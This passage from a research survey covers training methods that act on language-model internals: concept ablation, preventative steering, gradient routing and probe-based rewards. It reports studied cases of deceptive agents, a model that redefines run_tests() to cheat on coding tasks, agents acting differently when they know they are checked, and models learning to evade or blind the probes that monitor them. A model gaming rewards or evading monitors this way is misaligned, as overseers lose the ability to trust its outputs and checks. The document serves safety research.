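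Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the trained models could still tell their own knowledge from someone else's. In their scenario, the model and Bob have seen the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model must say where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time, so the models could still make the distinction, at least in that scenario. But the question is about what Bob believes, while the training concerned recommendations. If training changed only how a model handles recommendations, it would still score well on this test, even if it could no longer tell what Bob wants from what it wants itself.

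The deception tests can't settle this either, because Bob and the model want the same object in all of them. The honest answer is always the room the model would choose for itself, so a model that has become honest and one that treats Bob as itself would both pass. A better test would have Bob look for the pencil sharpener while the model wants the gaming computer. An honest model would send Bob to the sharpener, but one that had confused their goals might send him to the computer.

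In one published response after training, Mistral correctly sent Bob to the dining room, where the espresso machine was, but then said that the plastic fork in the bedroom was a decoy to mislead others. A single response is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the answer changed without the model's account of the situation becoming more honest.

Measurements inside the models are also ambiguous. The researchers compared activations on 52 new prompt pairs similar to those used in training. The mean squared difference across the MLP layers fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, even though deception had fallen by more than 90 percentage points. The researchers then found that the difference in Gemma's attention layers fell from 11 to 7.67. This is weaker confirmation because they chose this measure after the first one showed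 no change, and because the training loss had acted on an attention layer.

A squared difference can also fall because the activations become smaller. Multiplying every activation by 0.85 would reduce the squared difference by 28%, about as much as it fell in Mistral, without making the two sets of activations any more alike. ACT avoids this problem in its loss because its reference is fixed, whereas both sides of the self-other comparison come from the model being trained. Measuring the angle between the two sets would help show whether they had become more alike, since the angle doesn't depend on the activations' size.

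In a simpler experiment from the same paper, two simulated agents, one blue and one red, try to reach a goal, but only the blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then trained its network to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was in view, while continuing to reward it for deception. A second term in the loss kept its movements close to those of the original deceptive agent, to preserve its abilities. The blue agent still ended up behaving much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

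In this experiment, more overlap means the blue agent responds less to the presence of the red one. An agent that ignores its companion can neither lure it into a trap nor deliberately help it. The researchers expect a term that protects other abilities would also be useful for language models, whose training didn't include one. They have not yet tested the method on models trained to hide their intentions.

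## What happens when a concept is removed or supplied during training?

Designers without a reference run to match may still know of a concept the model should not pick up from its training data. They can remove that concept from the activations during training, supply it from outside so that the weights don't have to produce it, or confine what the model learns about it to a part of the network that they later delete. None of these methods requires a penalty in the loss.

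Much of this research concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

### Removing a concept

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

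1. Train a copy of the model on the data, and record how its residual-stream activations differ from the original model's.
2. Find the main directions of difference, and have a person or a language model read the text on which each direction is most active.
3. Select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Train the original model on the data, replacing h with h − QQᵀh at several layers on every forward pass.
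5. Stop making the replacement when training ends.

h is the residual stream, and the columns of Q are the selected directions, which have length one and are perpendicular to each other. If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the second axis, later layers receive (3, 0). The gradient also loses its second component when it passes back through this operation, so earlier layers get no signal to write more of the concept in that direction. Later layers can still recompute the concept, which is one reason to repeat the removal at several depths.

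*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced misalignment by an order of magnitude in the original experiments. But finding the directions required a model that had already become misaligned. Nadaf instead took them from an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model read the same responses after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, and Nadaf used the differences in its activations.

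Removing these directions while the model trained on bad advice lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the training data, with its score for doing so falling from 0.902 to zero. The two results are not independent, because both came from the same ratings of how aligned the answers were. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a bad character on request, so the training may have removed a broader ability and not just a harmful disposition.

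The timing and place of the removal both mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions only while a finished model was generating text, misalignment fell by 36%. Removing them from the weight gradient instead of the activations left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 26.6% against 26.7% without the filter. A filter on the gradient only stops the weights from moving in the listed directions, and other changes to the weights can still produce the same activations. The comparison with filtering activations isn't exact, because Nadaf trained fewer parts of the model in the weight experiments.

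### Supplying a concept

*Preventative steering* does the opposite. It comes from 2025 work by Runjin Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers prompt a model to display a trait and then its opposite, average the activations over each set of responses, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. During training they add it to the residual stream,

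h ← h + εv,

where ε sets the strength. They stop adding it when training ends.

If a vector that steers the model toward an unwanted trait already makes the training responses likely, building the trait into the weights reduces the loss less. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) analyses this effect by splitting the activations into an amount a along the trait direction, which steering changes to a + β, and a remainder that steering does not change.

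A simplified model shows what follows. Suppose the data fit best when the total amount of the trait is t, and the loss is ½(a + β − t)². Gradient descent then moves a toward t − β. If t is 10 and a starts at 2, the results are:

| Amount supplied (β) | Initial push on a | Amount left after steering ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +8 | 10 |
| +8 | 0 | 2 |
| +12 | −4 | −2 |
| −4 | +12 | 14 |

Supplying too much of a trait during training leaves the model with less of that trait than it had at the start, and steering away from the trait leaves the model with more. Real models have many directions and won't settle exactly at this balance, but experiments have found both effects.

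In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious responses and had another model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.9 after ordinary training and 37.5 after training with preventative steering. Steering with random vectors or a sycophancy vector of the same length barely lowered the score. The gradient pushed the activations toward the evil direction without steering and away from it with steering. When the researchers continued training an already malicious model on the same data, its score ended up 61 points lower with steering than without.

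Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered models away from a misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Subtracting a fixed vector therefore differs greatly from CAFT, which sets the component to zero whatever its size, so training can't lower the loss by making the component larger.

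Steering can also keep models from learning harmless behavior. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters to see whether the models would learn to write that way. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the output was in capitals, compared with 50.8% after steering at the strength used above. Stronger steering prevented almost all of the malice but also blocked the capitals, which have no obvious connection to malice.

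### Confining a concept to part of the network

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which examples. For chosen activations a, they compute

a_routed = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The result always equals a, so the output doesn't change. The mask m determines how much gradient reaches the weights behind those activations. They learn normally from an example when m is 1 and not at all when it is 0.

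In a simple test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty on large values to encourage specialisation. A second decoder, given only the half for 5–9, could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for all the others.

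To remove knowledge from a language model, the researchers add extra neurons before training, route selected words to them, and delete them afterwards. They then train the model briefly on other text to repair the damage. They first tried this on children's stories, to remove what the model knew about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of the relevant stories, routing removed more of this knowledge than discarding the labelled stories and training from scratch. With complete labels, discarding the stories was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed.

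Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage under partial labels to *absorption*. Neurons that learn from labelled examples also help with similar unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from the unlabelled examples. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

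A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". The table shows how much the model's loss rose on three kinds of text. The last column gives the rise after the repair and 20 more training steps on two biology examples, meant to restore the knowledge.

| Text | Rise after deletion | Rise after repair and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
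| Biology relevant to weapons | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, excluding the 20 words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone hurt performance on general text more than on biology. The selective effect appeared only after the repair, and it was small, although it extended well beyond the 20 words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a better trade-off with a later version called selective gradient masking, which also resisted deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge but uses training compute less efficiently.

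Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost in a grid world. The reward distinguished the two objects only in episodes where the agent was checked, and the agent could see when it was being checked. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when checked and otherwise go to it if it was nearby. The routed agent had one module for each object, and the researchers used only the diamond module after training. With checks on 5% of objects, it did about as well as other methods with six times as many. This worked because the diamond module could act sensibly on its own, which the researchers don't expect to hold in general.

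### Choosing what to learn from an example

In a February 2026 essay, Goodfire proposes combining such methods into a programme it calls intentional design. Goodfire sells interpretability technology, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. The essay is mostly a plan, and its main experimental example is the probe reward for reducing false statements.

To break a gradient down by feature, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into directions that people can often label. For feature i, the score is

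s_i = mean over t of f_i(t) (d_i · g_t),

where f_i(t) is how active the feature is at token t, d_i is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token. A large positive or negative score means that the example would push strongly on an active feature.

In the pirate example, a designer could read the labels and keep only the arithmetic. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might make this choice for every training example. Goodfire acknowledges that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because if the data require a concept, the model learns another way to express it. The essay says other algorithms can make the selection but gives no results for the pirate example. It also notes that ordinary methods could solve this case, for instance by generating arithmetic solutions without pirate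 speech.

Goodfire later published more direct evidence in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), which planted five traits, including overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness, in 5% of a model's training examples. Steering toward a planted trait during the last stage of training substantially reduced how often the finished model showed it, though the reduction varied by trait.

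The researchers describe this as *explaining away* a concept. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model π₀, the best final model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward, and β here sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward favours cheerful responses, steering makes them more likely under π₀ during training, so the weights have less to add. By the same reasoning, steering against a wanted trait should make the weights learn it more strongly.

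### The path of least resistance

Training defeats the plain gradient filter, but Nanda, who also worked on CAFT, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it won't necessarily defeat every such intervention. His reason is that gradient descent generally learns whatever solution is easiest. If a model can do its task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model can also do the task in the intended way, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the intended solution is to learn.

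Suppose a model would take 100 steps to learn an unwanted solution, 300 to learn the intended one, and 1,000 to learn a way around the intervention. The model learns the unwanted solution in ordinary training, but learns the intended one with the intervention. If there is no intended solution, the model trained with the intervention either finds the way around it or fails to fit the data before training stops.

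*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) describes a case in which a model can mostly fit the data without the concept. Chen and Arditi taught a model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. To the model, a new fact resembles an invented one, so it might learn the facts themselves or become more likely to make things up. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and still gave 79% accuracy. Steering only after training reduced hallucination by the same amount but left accuracy at 37%. The result supports Nanda's argument, although preventative steering's 14-point loss in accuracy compared with ordinary training is considerable.

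When the training data consist of the unwanted behaviour itself, there is no intended way to fit them. This was the case in Nadaf's experiment, where the model did not learn the bad advice while the directions were missing. The intervention remained effective through a second pass over the data, but it reduced performance on the task. A penalty on features related to misalignment was weaker. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found that it suppressed misalignment for one pass, but the misalignment returned with longer training. Both outcomes are consistent with the argument, which covers when an intervention needs to be robust but not how robust a given one is.

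Supplying a concept has an advantage in such cases, because the model can fit the data while the concept is present. Riché and colleagues tested this with *inoculation adapters*. They trained a small adapter on the unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it while a second adapter learned the task. They then discarded the first adapter. In one test, the task data contained only French written in a cipher, yet the resulting models learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

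Most real data mix wanted and unwanted lessons. Riché and colleagues compared methods on nine such mixtures, because any intervention that stops a model from learning will also prevent emergent misalignment, a problem that makes Nadaf's result hard to interpret. One mixture contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, from which the model should learn only to speak French. Preventative steering was among the best of the older methods. CAFT did worse on average, though the researchers had changed its procedure for finding directions. Stronger suppression of the unwanted trait often came with weaker learning of the wanted one, and the results were too uncertain to establish how much better the new adapters were.

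### What the model learns instead

When a trait stays rare after the intervention ends, the trained model itself produces less of it under the test conditions. The comparisons with random directions also show that the choice of direction mattered. Neither result identifies the procedure the model learned instead.

Researchers only partly understand why preventative steering produces this improvement. When Grant and colleagues cancelled the part of the gradient that lies along the trait direction, the method still worked, though less well. Most of the remaining malice disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed from the one used in training. A test in one context can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much of the trait the model has learned.

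For the bracket task, removing a concept could rule out a shortcut that depends on it, such as accepting every string that begins with an opening bracket. It couldn't turn Equal-Count into Nested, because removing the tally would disable both rules. Steering against the record of drops wouldn't help either, because the training strings don't reward computing it. These methods can discourage a known wrong solution, but designers who want a specific additional step still need something like swap training.

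Developers also need to know which concepts to label. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found large changes that the usual checks miss in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained models on hallucinated answers while steering them toward hallucination. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% without steering to 4.4% at the highest steering strength, while the hallucination score was still 77.3%. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests. Part of the drop in harmful responses may have been a recovery of refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened.

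Steering toward sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In a 14-billion-parameter model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while a second test showed no overall change and a third showed a small improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the researchers did not steer refusal, and a general knowledge test would not measure it.

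Absorption helps when designers have labelled only some examples of a known concept, but not when they have overlooked the concept. Bhalla and colleagues try to find overlooked concepts before training by searching for features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They found that training on the preferences in a widely used dataset made a model easier to jailbreak. This kind of search can find only concepts that the features capture. Goodfire acknowledges in its essay that current tools rely heavily on straight-line directions, although networks also represent information in curved structures. It also acknowledges that the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training.

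## What happens when an internal feature supplies the reward?

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the probe scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Here the probe grades what the model writes, which is different from making the probe's score part of the loss.

### Through the probe or around it

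Let h_w(x, y) be the activations of a model with weights w as it processes prompt x and response y. Let p(h) be the probability that a probe assigns to an unwanted concept, such as a false statement. If a developer adds λp(h) to the loss, the added gradient is

λ (∂p/∂h)(∂h/∂w).

The first factor gives the change in each activation that would lower the score, and the second connects those changes to the weights. Training can therefore lower the score without changing the text.

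If the probe supplies a reward instead, say R_w = 1 − p(h_w(x, y)), the aim is to maximise the average reward over the responses that the model might write. With π_w(y | x) as the probability of a response, the product rule gives

∇J(w) = E[ R_w ∇ log π_w(y | x) ] + E[ ∇R_w ].

The second term contains the gradient through the probe. Standard policy-gradient methods keep only the first term and treat the reward as a plain number. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the second term is zero because the copy's activations depend only on the text. In both cases, no gradient flows from the probe's score into the activations of the model being trained.

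The first term still favours any response that scores above average, for whatever reason. Suppose a model is correcting a false date and has three possible responses, with an average reward of 0.39:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right date | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.41 |
| A wrong date that the probe catches | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| A wrong date that the probe accepts | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.51 |

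Training makes both the first and the third response more likely. The right date gains more at first because the model already writes it more often, but the third response has the highest reward and would become the most likely with enough training. In some experiments, models have learned to evade the probes they were trained on.

Nanda is less worried about rewards than about gradients through a probe, though he says he doesn't know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed the opposite, because a gradient through one probe would mostly break that probe, while habits learned from a reward might defeat others too. Another comment there points out that using a probe to supply the reward isn't entirely new, since the reward models that companies have used to train chatbots are often language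 models with a linear layer on their final activations, which amounts to a probe.

A probe reward would be useless for the bracket task. Nested and Equal-Count give the same answer to every training string, so a probe on a frozen copy would give both rules the same reward. Probing the live network wouldn't help either, because standard methods for training on a reward ignore how the reward depends on the weights. A designer who wants the network to compute the record of drops needs a method that acts on the activations, such as a probe loss or swap training. A probe reward is better suited to outputs that are hard to check.

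### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested the probe reward from Goodfire's programme of intentional design on false statements by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Checking the facts in a long answer takes many web searches, which would cost too much to repeat for every response during training, so the researchers paid for the checking once and trained probes to predict its results.

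The model first answered about 20,000 factual questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out some five million claims, such as names, dates and citations, and checked them online. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. The model then tried to fix the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. These labels were enough to train four probes, which the researchers used in a loop:

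1. **Find doubtful claims.** The model answers a question. One probe marks where each claim starts and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go to the next stage.
2. **Ask the model about them.** In a separate context, a prompt tells the model that a grader has flagged a claim in a student's text. The model must keep, retract or correct the claim and write a short continuation. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
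3. **Score the attempts.** A frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt. One probe on its activations grades corrections and another grades retractions. The frozen copy also judges, in text, whether the attempt is readable and specific.
4. **Update the model.** The average reward of the 32 attempts is subtracted from each one's reward, and the weights move toward the better attempts.

The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate that it succeeded, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, or to at most 0.65 if the replacement is too vague. Retractions are easier, so their reward is at most about 0.62, and an adjustable deduction keeps the mix near 60 corrections to 40 retractions. Unreadable attempts receive −0.2. Keeping the claim receives 0, even if the claim was true.

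That last rule taught the model to give way whenever someone challenged it, rather than to reconsider the claim. About one in eight of the claims that the probes flagged was true. The original model stood by these true claims 37% of the time, and the trained model never did.

This may have contributed to a failure, found in about 3% of answers, in which the model's corrections disrupted the text. When asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began sensibly but then wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

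### Where the 58% comes from

The best-known result, a 58% reduction in false claims, is for the trained model running with its probes. The probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes. For each flagged claim, the model drafts 32 responses, the system uses the reward probes to help pick one, and the model continues writing with that response in its text. The averages below are for three training runs.

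| Stage of the comparison | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting what the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

If a developer uses the trained model without the probes, only the first 10 points remain. Training rewarded only the model's responses to flagged claims, not its original answers, so the improvement must have spread to ordinary writing through the shared weights. The model's answers still contained about 63 claims on average, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its word probabilities also moved away from the original model's somewhat more on false claims than on true ones. This is good evidence of a change inside the model, but it doesn't show what changed. The model may check its memory more effectively,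 or it may just avoid the kinds of detail it often gets wrong.

Supervised training on the probes' own training examples did not produce this improvement. In the one run the researchers evaluated fully, the number of false claims in ordinary answers did not change.

The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, doesn't require any change inside the model. Once a text contains a correction, the model tends to write more carefully and stop building on the original mistake. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the untrained model already gets a 24.9% reduction this way. Training therefore accounts for only about 10 of the 35 points.

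The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves, which resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but damaged 0.9 true ones. Here training did change what the model could do when challenged. With a single attempt per claim, the share of false claims caught by the probes that the model properly corrected rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. The extra retractions could be explained by the model becoming more willing to back down in general. But correcting a wrong date requires knowing the right one, so the extra corrections probably came from the model making more use of knowledge it already had.

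If the system uses single attempts throughout, it removes about 31% of false claims with the untrained model and 57% with the trained one. Gemini produced both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes it makes consistently would look like progress, although the researchers also checked a sample by hand.

### Did the probes still work afterwards?

The probes that find false claims caught 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. When the researchers used the probes with either set of activations to choose among 32 attempts by the trained model, the chosen attempts properly corrected 23% of the false claims and properly retracted about 32%. A developer can therefore run the whole system without keeping a second copy of the model.

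The reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could not have earned more by changing its own representations. The experiment therefore can't support Goodfire's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The result does show that the side effects of this training were too small to spoil the probes.

They may have been small because the model changed little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined several other models trained by reinforcement learning and found that their activations were almost identical to those of the models they started from. A probe for safety-related content worked as well as before, but this is only weak evidence that it would still work after a larger change.

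The experiment is stronger evidence for the probes as a source of information. When the original model wrote 256 attempts for each claim and graded them itself in text, the attempts it chose handled 22% of the caught claims properly. The reward probes, using the same model's activations, chose attempts that handled 34% properly. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later trained a reward probe on 500 labeled responses, and the labels cost about $2.43.

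An accurate probe can still be a poor reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe on a frozen model to train a generator of practice problems. It found that a probe can classify held-out examples well yet give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes. Each score is then close to the average, so the model learns almost nothing. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project on arithmetic puzzles, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) saw performance collapse when they added a nearly perfect correctness probe to the reward.

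### Preference training and a probe loss side by side

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both ways of using a probe on the same one-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had no safety training. Their probes detected toxic language from the average activations in one layer.

For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. The probe chose the least toxic reply, y⁺, and the most toxic, y⁻. The researchers then minimised

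−log σ( β log[π_w(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π_w(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where π₀ is the original model, β sets how strongly training holds the model close to it, and σ turns a number into a probability. The probe doesn't appear in this formula. It only decides which reply counts as better, so no gradient passes through it. For comparison, the researchers also let an ordinary text classifier choose the replies.

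In the supervised version, the model learned to predict toxic comments. The loss included the probe's score, and gradients flowed through the probe. The aim was for the model to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic.

Accuracy in the table is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The original probes were used in training, the held-out probes were not, and the researchers trained the new probes afterwards.

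| Training | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

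Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. Preference training reduced toxicity and left the original probe more accurate than the probe loss did. After training with the probe loss, a new probe recovered the lost accuracy, so the information was still easy to read. Wehner and Fritz believe that the probe loss mostly lowered all replies' scores without changing their order. If so, a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic replies until someone reset the threshold.

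They suggest that preference training preserves what the probe detects because the model has to tell good replies from bad ones. But a model trained on the classifier's choices also has to make that distinction, and its probes performed worst.

The results are also very noisy. They come from one run per method and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% toxicity is three replies. Making the probe penalty 1,000 times stronger had no consistent effect. The two methods used different data for different purposes, so comparing them is a weak test of whether a gradient through the probe causes the damage. The researchers say they can't tell whether the preference-trained models stopped producing toxic content internally or only stopped writing it in their replies.

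### Penalising reward hacking

Toxicity is easy to detect in text and brings the model no reward. The 2025 benchmark *Steering RL Training* tested probes on a behaviour that the task does reward. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve programming problems, and its prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. The model could define its own run_tests(), which replaced the real tests. It almost never did so at first, but it learned to within about 100 steps of training and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems.

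The benchmark compares two responses to a suspicious solution. A *penalty* subtracts as much reward as a correct solution would earn, and *screening* leaves the solution out of the update. Either can use a probe, a language model acting as judge, or the true labels, with or without random errors.

With the probe penalty, cheating stayed at 0% in all three runs, although the probe classified only 80% of solutions correctly during training. When the penalty was instead based on true labels with 10% random errors, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%.

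The rewards explain how a fairly accurate penalty can fail. Correct formatting earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns 3, so a cheating solution gets 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. With 90% caught, cheating earns an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

while an honest but wrong solution earns only 0.5. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would bring the average for cheating down to −0.1, but honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake would suffer more. The share of cheating that a monitor catches can therefore matter more than its overall accuracy. This may be why the probe did so well, though the benchmark's own suggestion is that it detected early signs of cheating.

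Later work was less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the programming task to ten runs per method and twice as many steps, with probes reading the live model. Under a simple probe penalty, models still learned to cheat in most runs, and they ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

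The probes' training examples probably explain much of the difference. In the 2025 benchmark, the probe was trained on examples from models that had already cheated on this kind of problem, whereas the later study's simple probe was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on solutions from three earlier runs of the same task, it again suppressed cheating, including when the training problems came in a new order. But this method requires developers to have already discovered how the models cheat.

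Runs were also more likely to learn to cheat when the honest solution was harder. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest problem set learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easiest. This fits Nanda's argument that an intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the intended solution is to learn.

The researchers then used easier problems, a more sensitive threshold and screening together in two other tasks. In a medical task where agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earned partial credit, the improved probe method reduced this agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that credit. Accuracy fell by about one point. In a task that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, the model invented facts, and the method reduced this by only nine points.

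That last result looks odd because Prasad and colleagues also used probes against false claims and succeeded. An important difference is that their model got no reward for inventing facts, while in the biography task the reward for detail worked directly against the probe.

### Should probes be retrained during training?

In the biography task, the probe detected 68% of invented facts in its training dataset but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent more. The obvious remedy is to retrain the probe on the model's latest responses. Nanda expects this to make the model's training more effective, but worries that repeatedly retraining the probe could leave the concept unreadable to any probe.

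The commenter who doubted this distinguished three outcomes of training on a probe. The model may change as intended, it may change its representation in a way that a new probe can still read, or it may make the concept unreadable to such probes. Suppose the chances are 70%, 25% and 5%. If developers retrain the probe and train the model on it again whenever the second outcome occurs, and the chances stay the same, the model eventually changes as intended in 93% of cases and the concept becomes unreadable in 7%. Retraining would then be worthwhile for anyone who thought the first round was.

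If Nanda is right that each round adds pressure, the chances get worse instead. For example, if a model that has changed its representation once has a 50% chance of becoming unreadable in the next round, the total risk rises from 5% to 17.5%. Developers also can't easily tell which outcome they got, so retraining on a fixed schedule would keep putting pressure on models that had already changed as intended.

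The commenter even suggested that constant retraining might make it safe to send gradients through the probe, since the model could never gain for long by moving away from one version. Nobody in the discussion had evidence either way. The closest evidence comes from the toxicity study, in which Wehner and Fritz cycled through ten quite different probes during supervised training. New probes still reached an accuracy of 0.957 afterwards. But all ten came from the original model, so the study didn't test updating the probes as the model changes, which is the part that Nanda fears.

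A developer could avoid some of this risk by retraining the probe on new responses but always reading the activations from the same frozen copy of the model. The probe would then learn about new kinds of false claim, and the model being trained would not earn more reward by making its own activations harder to read. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe can't detect from the frozen copy's activations.

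## Can training data be chosen so that a particular algorithm forms?

The choice of training examples can push a network toward a particular algorithm even if the loss doesn't refer to the network's internals. On the bracket task, Nested and Equal-Count give the same answer for every training string, but some strings may be harder to handle with one rule than with the other. If so, designers could favour Nested by changing how often each kind of string appears, without adding strings on which the rules disagree. In Wang and Murfet's version of this approach, which they call *patterning*, the designer specifies the desired change in the network's internal structure and solves for the change in the data that should produce it.

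### Solving for the data

In patterning, the designer uses a number to measure each aspect of internal structure they want to control, such as how far an attention head's weights can vary before predictions get worse. The *susceptibility* of that number is how much it changes when the training data shift slightly toward a particular example. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

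For small shifts, the relation is linear:

dμ = χ dh

Here dμ lists the changes in the structural measures, and dh lists the changes in how much weight each example gets. χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measure and a column for each example. The designer chooses dμ and needs to find dh. There are usually far more examples than measures, so many different shifts would work. The solution is

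dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺, the pseudoinverse of χ, selects the smallest shift that works, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a designer wants a measure to fall by 1 for Nested and rise by 1 for Equal-Count, and the data contain three kinds of string:

| Kind of string | Effect on Nested | Effect on Equal-Count | Change in weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
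| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The measure for Nested changes by 3 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.5 = −1, and the measure for Equal-Count changes by 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.5 = +1. In this example, each string's change in weight is proportional to the difference between its effects on the two measures. Wang and Murfet use that difference as an approximation on the real task.

They can estimate susceptibilities without retraining. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained network, using gradient descent with added noise and a pull back toward the original weights. The susceptibility to example x is then

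χ_x = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ_x(w) − L(w) ],

where φ(w) is the structural measure for a copy with weights w, ℓ_x(w) is its loss on x, and L(w) is its average loss. If the copies with a high φ tend to do badly on x, giving x more weight makes those copies less probable. The average φ then falls, so the susceptibility is negative.

### How tightly the data constrain a solution

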